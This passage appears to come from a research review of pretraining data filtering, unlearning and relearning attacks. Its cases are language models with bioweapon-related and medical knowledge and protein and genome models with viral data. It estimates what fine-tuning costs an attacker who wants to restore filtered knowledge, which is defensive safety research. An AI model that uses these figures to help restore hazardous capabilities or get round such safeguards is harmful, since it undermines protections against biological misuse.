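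Both methods disrupt the model's use of its knowledge without directly erasing that knowledge from the weights. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves, so a little more training on a relevant task revives them.

A test by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance* supports this account. They applied circuit breaking to a model that had learned about dangerous biology, then fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Its score on biology questions quickly rose again. Models that had never been trained on most of the relevant biology didn't improve after the same fine-tuning, so the first model must have kept its knowledge through circuit breaking rather than relearned it from the articles.

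Rathi and Radford (2026) saw similar fragility in RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Just after unlearning, their model's loss on medical text was about three times that of a model trained without most medical text. The loss then fell steeply in the first few steps of fine-tuning on medicine. A low score can't show whether knowledge is hidden or missing, but the speed of relearning can help, as it did with the speech models that relearned German faster than a model with no earlier exposure to it.

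### Removing biology from a model with 6.9 billion weights

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Half of the midtraining data was more web text, and the rest was mainly academic papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would be a strong baseline.

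The forget domain, the subject the filter should make the model worse at, was background knowledge related to biological weapons. This knowledge was measured with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are a harmless proxy for information that would help someone build a weapon.

Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a test that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answers. Random guessing would give 25% on either test.

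The filter has two steps. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In the second, a small classifier trained on labelled papers determines which flagged documents to remove. On one test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the classifier is used to keep the others from being removed. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

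A developer can also skip the classifier and remove everything the list flags. This strict version removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents, while the two-step version removed about 5% of midtraining documents. What O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter is strict throughout. Their weak filter is strict in pretraining and uses both steps in midtraining. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little text. The table shows their accuracy:

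| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-step | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They may have retained some knowledge, or the options may still have contained clues. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The apparent gain from the weak filter came almost entirely from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

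The filtered models might have scored lower because the filter had also removed practice with exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving out any that mentioned the filtered biology. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The researchers stopped increasing the unfiltered model's training once it reached 50% on the full benchmark, so the experiment shows how filtering affects a model with modest knowledge of the subject.

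### How much the midtraining data matters

When the pretraining filter was strict, making the midtraining filter strict too lowered the average of the two biology scores in the table from 30.4% to 29.9%. When pretraining used the two-step filter, the same change raised the average from 30.5% to 31.0%. Neither difference means much, because the unfiltered model's score varies by about half a point between repeats of the same test in the paper. The strict midtraining filter lowered the average on general benchmarks both times, by 2.3 points and 1.2 points.

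A developer could therefore use the more careful filter, which keeps more useful science, in midtraining without a clear loss of protection. But none of these models was filtered in only one stage, so the results don't show how much biology a model would learn if the hazardous documents were missing from pretraining but present in midtraining. That comparison would bear most directly on timing. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered models from the end of pretraining, so another group could run the experiment without repeating that expensive stage.

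O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to a filtered model's midtraining data. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include subtle or blatant falsehoods, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to replace than ignorance. The filtered model did learn slightly more slowly during later fine-tuning, as measured by tests that showed the answer options, but on the other tests the false documents tended to raise its biology scores. The researchers suspect that the rewrites made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

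### Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 biology papers that experts had assembled along with the WMDP-Bio questions. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Earlier studies of similar safeguards tested at most 3,000 steps, and many tested fewer than 100.

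All the models improved, but the filtered ones still ended with lower scores than the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, describes filtering as resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, because the researchers expect that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge.

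The filtered models therefore didn't regain the unfiltered model's knowledge or even match its score, although the test favoured relearning because its questions came from papers in the fine-tuning set. But O'Brien and colleagues tried only a few ways of fine-tuning and warn that others could work better, so their result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The resistance also applies only to knowledge stored in the weights, because a filtered model can still use a document in its prompt.

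Their result seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that models trained only on the safest documents were slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from almost any text. On this view, a filtered model may try to answer a dangerous question and get the answer wrong.

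### Filtering single words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, but the same document can contain both hazardous and harmless passages. Rathi and Radford measured this problem using medicine as the domain to be forgotten, because small models learn enough of it to test. Only about 23% of the documents in their web corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

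A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but learned some French from French phrases quoted in a few of them.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. They tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In loss masking, the training loss becomes

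loss = −Σ mₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Take the sentence "She swallowed the warfarin and fed the cat." The model reads "warfarin" and can use it to predict the words that follow, but it gets no training on predicting "warfarin" itself. The other method, removal, also replaces "warfarin" with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

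They compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods did the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine in the retain domain (everything the filter should leave intact).

Larger models lost more from filtering. Rathi and Radford measure this as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the estimated compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

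Training data increased in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 7,000-fold slowdown is thus equivalent to making the model about 84 times smaller (√7,000 ≈ 84), which means the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million weights. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the exact figure seems to rely on extending a trend line. It is easier to trust the finding that the slowdown grows with model size, because unfiltered models kept getting better at medicine as they grew, while filtered ones improved much more slowly.

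The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on general subjects did not drop noticeably, though token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. Their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

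These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but the model then does somewhat worse on other subjects. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a hazardous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

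In models with up to 521 million weights, they also varied when filtering began. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown. The remaining 60% of training contained almost no medical text, but that wasn't enough to erase what the model had learned. Starting late also meant the model saw more medical text in total, so the experiment doesn't show that early text teaches more than late text.

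Rathi and Radford infer from this result that a developer could train a filtered subject back into a model fairly efficiently. But they didn't test the reverse order, with the filter on at first and off at the end. Early medical text leaves lasting knowledge, but we can't infer from that how quickly a model would learn from the same text late in training.

### How much text it takes to catch up

A compute slowdown of 7,000 describes how little a model knows before anyone fine-tunes it, and doesn't mean that relearning takes 7,000 times as much training. To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion weights, compared with reversing RMU, it took 13 times as many tokens to reverse token removal, 3 times as many to reverse loss masking, and 1.5 times as many to reverse document filtering.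 Under every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up, and the share fell fastest with RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report the actual numbers of tokens for models trained in a similar way, also with medicine as the forget domain. They added a method of their own, which combines document filtering with active suppression. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they update the weights in the direction that raises the loss on medical documents instead of lowering it. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

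| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression helped more as the models grew, and at the largest size it multiplied the number of tokens needed for relearning by about 20, to 2.09 million. That is still only 0.01% of the tokens that model saw in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began while keeping the number of suppression steps equal. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made relearning harder than starting at the beginning, but by 521 million weights the advantage was small. Relearning then took 16 times as many tokens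 as after filtering alone with the late start, compared with 13.5 times with the early one. The late start also did more damage to performance on biology.

The figures for document filtering are so low that the models may not have relearned much medicine. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, too short to cover much of the subject. Most of the fall in loss probably came from adapting to the vocabulary and structure of journal articles. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had not been fine-tuned on such articles. Fine-tuning it on the same papers before the comparison would better show how much medical knowledge the filtered model still lacked.

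Glarou and Jaggi's results are direct evidence that equal loss doesn't mean equal knowledge. They kept fine-tuning their two largest models well past the point where the loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, yet the model with suppression still answered medical questions worse than the one with filtering alone. Rathi and Radford measured only loss after relearning, so their comparison can't show whether their models could answer medical questions as well as an unfiltered one.

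This may also explain why document filtering looks much weaker here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens. They tested whether a model could answer questions, which requires particular facts, whereas a model can lower its loss on a paper by learning how papers are written. Their models were also larger, and their forget domain was narrower. None of the three groups checked whether a model can combine the facts it relearned, which was the hardest test for facts that models learned late.

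### Refusing questions about a subject the model never learned

Developers may still want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions instead of making up an answer. In experiments with toxic text, models that had seen some of it were easier to make less toxic afterwards, which suggests that teaching a filtered model to refuse could be difficult. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same applies to knowledge by training their chat models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests.

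The model trained with token removal best learned to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. It refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

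Their explanation is that a model can easily separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. After token removal, nearly every medical term is unfamiliar, so the model can learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains unfamiliar terms. Toxic language is different because it consists mostly of common words, and to recognise the harm, the model needs to have seen how people use them. Consistent with this, models with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Filtering two hazardous subjects would make it harder for a developer to get the model to answer questions about one and refuse those about the other.

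Rathi and Radford didn't test how well these refusals survive further training. If the model refuses because medical terms are unfamiliar, fine-tuning on medical text could weaken the refusals while it restores the knowledge.

### Whether the cost of relearning is high enough

O'Brien and colleagues themselves object that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to continue for thousands more.

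*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of relearning the filtered knowledge through fine-tuning. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so the paper estimates that a single run updating all the weights would need close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips.

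Maiwald and colleagues treat $50 as the price of recovering the lost performance, but according to EleutherAI, the filtered models were still noticeably worse after the run. The $50 therefore covers only the partial relearning that O'Brien and colleagues observed, and nobody has measured the price of full recovery. A run ten times as long would cost only about $500, but it would need either ten times as much text or about twenty passes over the same papers. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, repeating a specialised corpus stopped helping after about five passes.

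For that reason, the supply of suitable text may limit an attacker more than computing power does. The WMDP benchmark's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, about 4,000 times the price of the run. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would spend less because they wouldn't need to write exam questions, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest tens of thousands of dollars for the data. They expect text about real weapons to be harder to assemble than this harmless proxy, because it would take rarer expertise. But they say researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well a model learns from it. A small or carelessly chosen collection might restore more knowledge than they expect.

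Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people would also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. This lack of skill would protect a model after unlearning just as well as a model trained on filtered data, so it isn't a reason to prefer filtering. The need for suitable data is a reason, because restoring filtered knowledge requires text on the subject itself, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking.

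## Filtered protein and genome models and the cost of recovery

When a filtered language model catches up on medical papers, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is medical knowledge and how much is familiarity with how papers are written. What a text filter removed is also uncertain, because hazardous facts appear in documents about other subjects. Protein models largely avoid both problems, and Maiwald and colleagues used them to measure how much further training a filtered model needs to fully match an unfiltered one.

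### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. Developers usually train models on these strings with masked language modelling, in which they hide some of the letters and the model predicts them from the letters on both sides. The loss is calculated as it is for text, with letters in place of tokens.

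Natural selection removes most changes that break a protein, so the surviving sequences contain a lot of information about which amino acids can go where. A model that predicts hidden amino acids well has learned some of this information, and biologists use such models to predict which mutations will damage a protein or to design new proteins. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein designed with the company's model of the same name. The protein's sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

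The same abilities could help someone modify a dangerous virus, so some developers exclude viral proteins from the training data of models whose weights they plan to publish. These models also allow cleaner experiments than text models do. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so developers can remove viral proteins by label rather than relying on a classifier. Proteins have the same format in pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, so a model gains little from adapting to a new format. The models are also small enough for researchers to train an unfiltered version at every size for comparison.

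### Nested filters at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used open family, and trained their own models from scratch with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size. The full corpus had about 49.5 million proteins, and each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
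|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect any organism with complex cells | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and closely related proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion weights they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters, which made 23 models in all.

They tested the models in three ways. One was the loss on hidden letters in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that no model had trained on. Another was predicting the effects of mutations. With a position hidden, the score for a mutation is

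log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

and the researchers compared the ranking of these scores with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last test was contact prediction, which asks which amino acids touch when the protein folds, even though they are at least 24 positions apart on the chain.

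### Larger models lost more

The effect of filtering on viral proteins grew with model size:

| Model size | Rise in viral loss, all viruses removed | Rise in viral loss, relatives removed too | Change in rank correlation for viral mutations, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
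| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

The mutation results are statistically clear only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 1.6 percentage points in the model with 150 million weights and 2.8 in the model with 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, removing all viruses changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

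The filtered models improved at viral proteins as they grew, but less than the unfiltered ones did. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, both rose by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the kind of data.

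The rise in loss varied widely between viruses, so a developer worried about a particular virus can't rely on the average. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in the largest model. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering could worsen those predictions the most. At 650 million weights, the loss on influenza A proteins rose by only 0.008. That small rise may be partly due to the test design, since the researchers had removed close relatives of several hundred influenza proteins from every model's training data, including the unfiltered model's.

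Narrow filters had a larger effect per protein removed. At 650 million weights, removing only the human-infecting viruses raised the viral loss by 0.102, while the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters mainly harmed predictions about the families they removed, which means that training on one viral family did little to improve a model's predictions about another. Training on close relatives helped more, especially in large models. At 3 billion weights, removing the relatives as well made the rise in loss about 50% larger. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* likewise found that related text supplied part of the benefit of seeing a subject early.

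### What it cost to restore the withheld proteins

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed. They counted a model as recovered on a given test at the first check where it matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked most models only every 500 training steps, so they know only which two checks recovery fell between, and they report the amount of training it took as an interval. They checked the largest model's loss only four times, so its interval is the widest.

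The table gives the computation in exaFLOPs, each of which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The prices assume $4 for an hour on an H100 chip running at 34% of its peak speed:

| Model size | Computation to recover viral loss | Price | Price to recover viral mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
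| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | $16–23 |

By the same calculation, pretraining the largest model would cost about $19,000, so undoing the filter cost less than half a percent as much. The loss figures are also for a group that was slow to recover: viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. In the model with 650 million weights, the loss on proteins from human-infecting viruses had already recovered by the first check, at a cost of $2 or less.

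By the time the 650-million-parameter model had caught up on viral proteins, recovery training had raised its loss on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026. This increase was larger than the one caused by filtering, but small compared with the gaps of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins that the training had closed.

Viral proteins made up 0.88% of the full corpus, so if they are about average in length, an unfiltered model saw roughly 2.8 billion tokens of them during pretraining. The largest filtered model caught up after seeing between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, at a lower learning rate. The late data therefore reduced the loss more per token than the early data did, perhaps because no later training overwrote it.

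Some abilities can remain weaker even when the average has recovered. On a separate set of 45 experiments with viral mutations, some results were still below the unfiltered model's at the end of fine-tuning. No model fell short by more than 0.05 on more than two experiments, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. On contact prediction, the retrained models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones on nearly every measure.

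Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the recovered model responds to further training as an unfiltered one does. They fine-tuned three versions of the largest model on laboratory measurements of mutations, repeating each run with three seeds. The recovered version finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins it hadn't trained on, and within 0.005 on non-viral ones. The still-filtered version finished 0.063 behind on the viral proteins. In this test, at least, late exposure left no hidden weakness of the kind that Feng and colleagues found when they retrained language models on chemistry. But the two tests differ, because the chemistry training was unrelated to the skill that Feng and colleagues' models lost.

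In another run, the fine-tuning data contained measurements of non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. Most of this gain seems to be general skill at predicting mutations, because the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, and the gap between the two only narrowed from 0.116 to 0.091. O'Brien and colleagues did not see recovery from harmless data when they fine-tuned their filtered language models on Wikipedia.

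The protein models recovered fully, while the language models of O'Brien and colleagues did not. One likely reason is the amount of fine-tuning, which was 0.06% of the original training for the language models and up to 0.42% for the largest protein model. The protein models were also fine-tuned on all the viral proteins that the filter had removed, though not on the non-viral relatives removed by the broadest filter, whereas the language models were fine-tuned on a separate collection of papers. For viruses, the withheld data is mostly public, and the prices above leave out the work of finding and preparing it. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins but may not be for other kinds of data.

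The researchers trained the models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so recovery might require more fine-tuning after longer training. However, the researchers tried only one kind of fine-tuning, and a more efficient method may exist. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain.

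### Whether recovery gets relatively harder with size

Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover their language-modelling performance. Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medical text, where the share shrank as models grew. If larger models do need relatively more training to recover, filtering would become a stronger safeguard as models grow.

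The difference between the two groups' pretraining budgets could by itself explain their opposite trends. Suppose the number of tokens needed for recovery grows as Nᵃ, where N is the number of weights. Rathi and Radford increased pretraining in proportion to model size, so the tokens needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining tokens, would scale as Nᵃ ÷ N, which falls as N grows if a is less than 1. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share would scale as Nᵃ, which rises if a is greater than 0. Both trends would therefore hold if a is between 0 and 1.

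The measurements fit this explanation. Recovery took the equivalent of 0.26–0.39 billion tokens at 150 million weights and 0.92–1.05 billion at 650 million, which puts the exponent *a* between about 0.6 and 0.95. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which resembled those of Rathi and Radford, the number of tokens needed to reverse token filtering rose by 44% as the models grew about ninefold. Pretraining also grew ninefold, so recovery fell as a share of pretraining, but the same token counts would have been a rising share of a fixed amount of pretraining.

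The conversion also weakens the evidence for the rise at the largest model sizes. The largest protein model recovered after somewhere between 0.79 and 1.31 billion tokens, and the range for the 650-million-weight model falls entirely within that interval. The share could therefore have risen, stayed level or fallen between those two sizes. The compute ranges are separate only because the larger model uses about four times as much compute per token. On mutation prediction, however, the largest model needed more tokens than the next largest.

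Different budgets also change how much a model has to relearn, so they may not be the whole explanation. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.058 after 25,000 steps of pretraining and by 0.147 after 150,000. If Maiwald and colleagues had given their smaller models less pretraining, those models would probably have had smaller gaps and closed them sooner, which would raise a. Settling the question would require training the same family of models under both kinds of budget.

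The medical and protein models also had different things to relearn. The medical models probably caught up largely by adapting to the style of journal articles, which a larger model may do faster. The protein models had no new style to learn. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster at each step, but they took longer to recover because they started further behind. The fine-tuning also differed, since Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that worked fastest for each model, while the protein experiments used one rate for all sizes.

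An attacker pays the absolute cost of recovery, which rises with model size in both the protein models and Glarou and Jaggi's models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it grew in proportion to size, restoring a model with 98 billion weights, like the largest version of ESM3, would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,600. The cost would have to grow much faster than model size to deter a well-funded group.

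### Published models that use this safeguard

Developers already rely on this kind of filtering. EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from the training set of its open model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Maiwald and colleagues cite results showing that the removal made the model substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but did little harm elsewhere.

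Evo 2 applies the idea to whole genomes. It is an open model that predicts the next letter of DNA, and its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals, plants and fungi) from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

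The finished model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the developers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. They also warned that later training on a specific task might get around the safeguard. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a progress report from the project's lead organisation, repeats these findings and calls for more safety work as biological models become more capable.

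In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested that warning by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so extra training on viral DNA in general can't explain the gain. On a prediction task relevant to misuse, involving a virus absent from the fine-tuning data, the model trained on human viruses scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

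Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can restore such abilities to some degree, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.6 would be a complete recovery if an unfiltered version had scored the same, but most of the ability would still be missing if an unfiltered version had scored 0.9. Training an unfiltered copy of the larger version would take about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 400 times as many as the largest protein model needed. It would also create the model that the developers were trying to avoid building when they left out the viruses.

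## Choosing what to withhold, delay or give back

A developer that filters virology out of pretraining data withholds it from vaccine researchers too. The developer then has to decide whether to restore that knowledge, and for which users. It can limit a version with the restored knowledge to approved users only if it keeps that version's weights private.

### Filtering from start to finish

The simplest procedure is to remove the material from every stage of training. This takes little computation, but it needs a classifier that recognises the material, and a classifier's test score can be misleading.

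Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones, then tested six kinds of classifier on them. The best was Sonnet itself, prompted with a written definition of harmful content. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

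The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data. Combining the small classifier with the prompted one slightly raised scores on dangerous questions, while the small classifier alone lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the small classifier removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer may therefore have to train a trial model to find out whether a filter works.

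Filtering is also expensive when several groups of users need access to different subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that five combinations of subjects would take five pretraining runs.

### Starting clean and adding the material later

A developer can instead filter harmful material out of only the early part of pretraining, then introduce it in rewritten form with an explanation of the harm, as Sam and colleagues did. This requires a model to rewrite the material and enough training afterwards for the new text to have an effect. In Lu and colleagues' models, the protection from such text disappeared after 500 million tokens of other material, so the developer should also keep including it until pretraining ends.

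Attaching warnings to training data can shape how a model behaves, but it can't keep knowledge from anyone who uses the model. A model that has read about a pathogen with warnings attached still knows about the pathogen. Delaying exposure doesn't keep the knowledge out either, since protein models that saw viral sequences only after pretraining caught up with models trained on unfiltered data.

### A separate version for approved users

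In model branching, the developer pretrains one model on filtered data, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on a different withheld subject. Roland and colleagues tested this with models of 800 million weights. They pretrained on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code, and withheld about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During fine-tuning, they mixed the withheld text with general text to limit forgetting.

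For comparison, they pretrained separate models with one of the subjects in the training data from the start. They scored every model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as an unfiltered model did 60% of the way through its training.

The fine-tuned copies closely matched the separately pretrained models, both on the subject they were meant to know and on those they weren't. With so little data per subject, about 0.25% of the general text, seeing it early or late made little difference. Roland and colleagues expect larger differences with more specialised data or repeated passes over it, which would fit the advantage of early exposure in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They measured only loss, so the copies might still be worse at answering questions.

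Five full copies take a lot of storage and compute. A smaller alternative freezes the base model and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, for each subject. The adapters did as well as full copies when used one at a time. With all four switched on, the model got worse at every subject, so a user who needs virology and cybersecurity together might need an adapter trained on both.

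Branching also complicates safety training. If the developer fine-tunes a finished assistant on virology papers, the assistant may refuse fewer harmful requests, as other models did after fine-tuning on mathematics. The developer would need to test each version separately and perhaps repeat some of the safety training.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can also receive the withheld documents in its prompt, with no further training. To test whether it could use them, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered biology and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer unaided and others could answer from the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

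For legitimate use, a developer with private weights could therefore connect approved users to a restricted library, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer could correct a document or withdraw a person's access at once, which is harder with a model that person has already downloaded. But the questions tested only whether a model can find an answer in a short text, not whether it can connect findings from fifty papers or identify which paper it needs.

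The kind of filter may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues' models were still trained on plenty of ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford's token removal leaves nearly every medical term unfamiliar, which could make medical documents harder for the model to understand. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The result means filtering protects against misuse only by people who don't have the documents. Anyone who has a paper can paste it into a prompt, and a model with web search may find it on its own. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so if the model can turn many documents into a plan.

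Circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt, so a developer could combine it with filtering in the public version. The developer would have to leave circuit breaking out of the version for approved users, who need the model to read such text. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried, including circuit breaking, held up when they fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

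### How gradient routing confines knowledge

The remaining option is to train on everything but store the hazardous knowledge in weights that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of the network learn from which text.

A network computes its prediction in a forward pass, then works backwards to find how each weight should change. Gradient routing alters only the backward pass. For a layer with output a, it uses

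m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two parts always add up to a, so the prediction is unchanged. Where m = 1, the units learn normally, and where m = 0, the text has no effect on the weights that feed into them. The developer chooses m for each unit and each piece of text.

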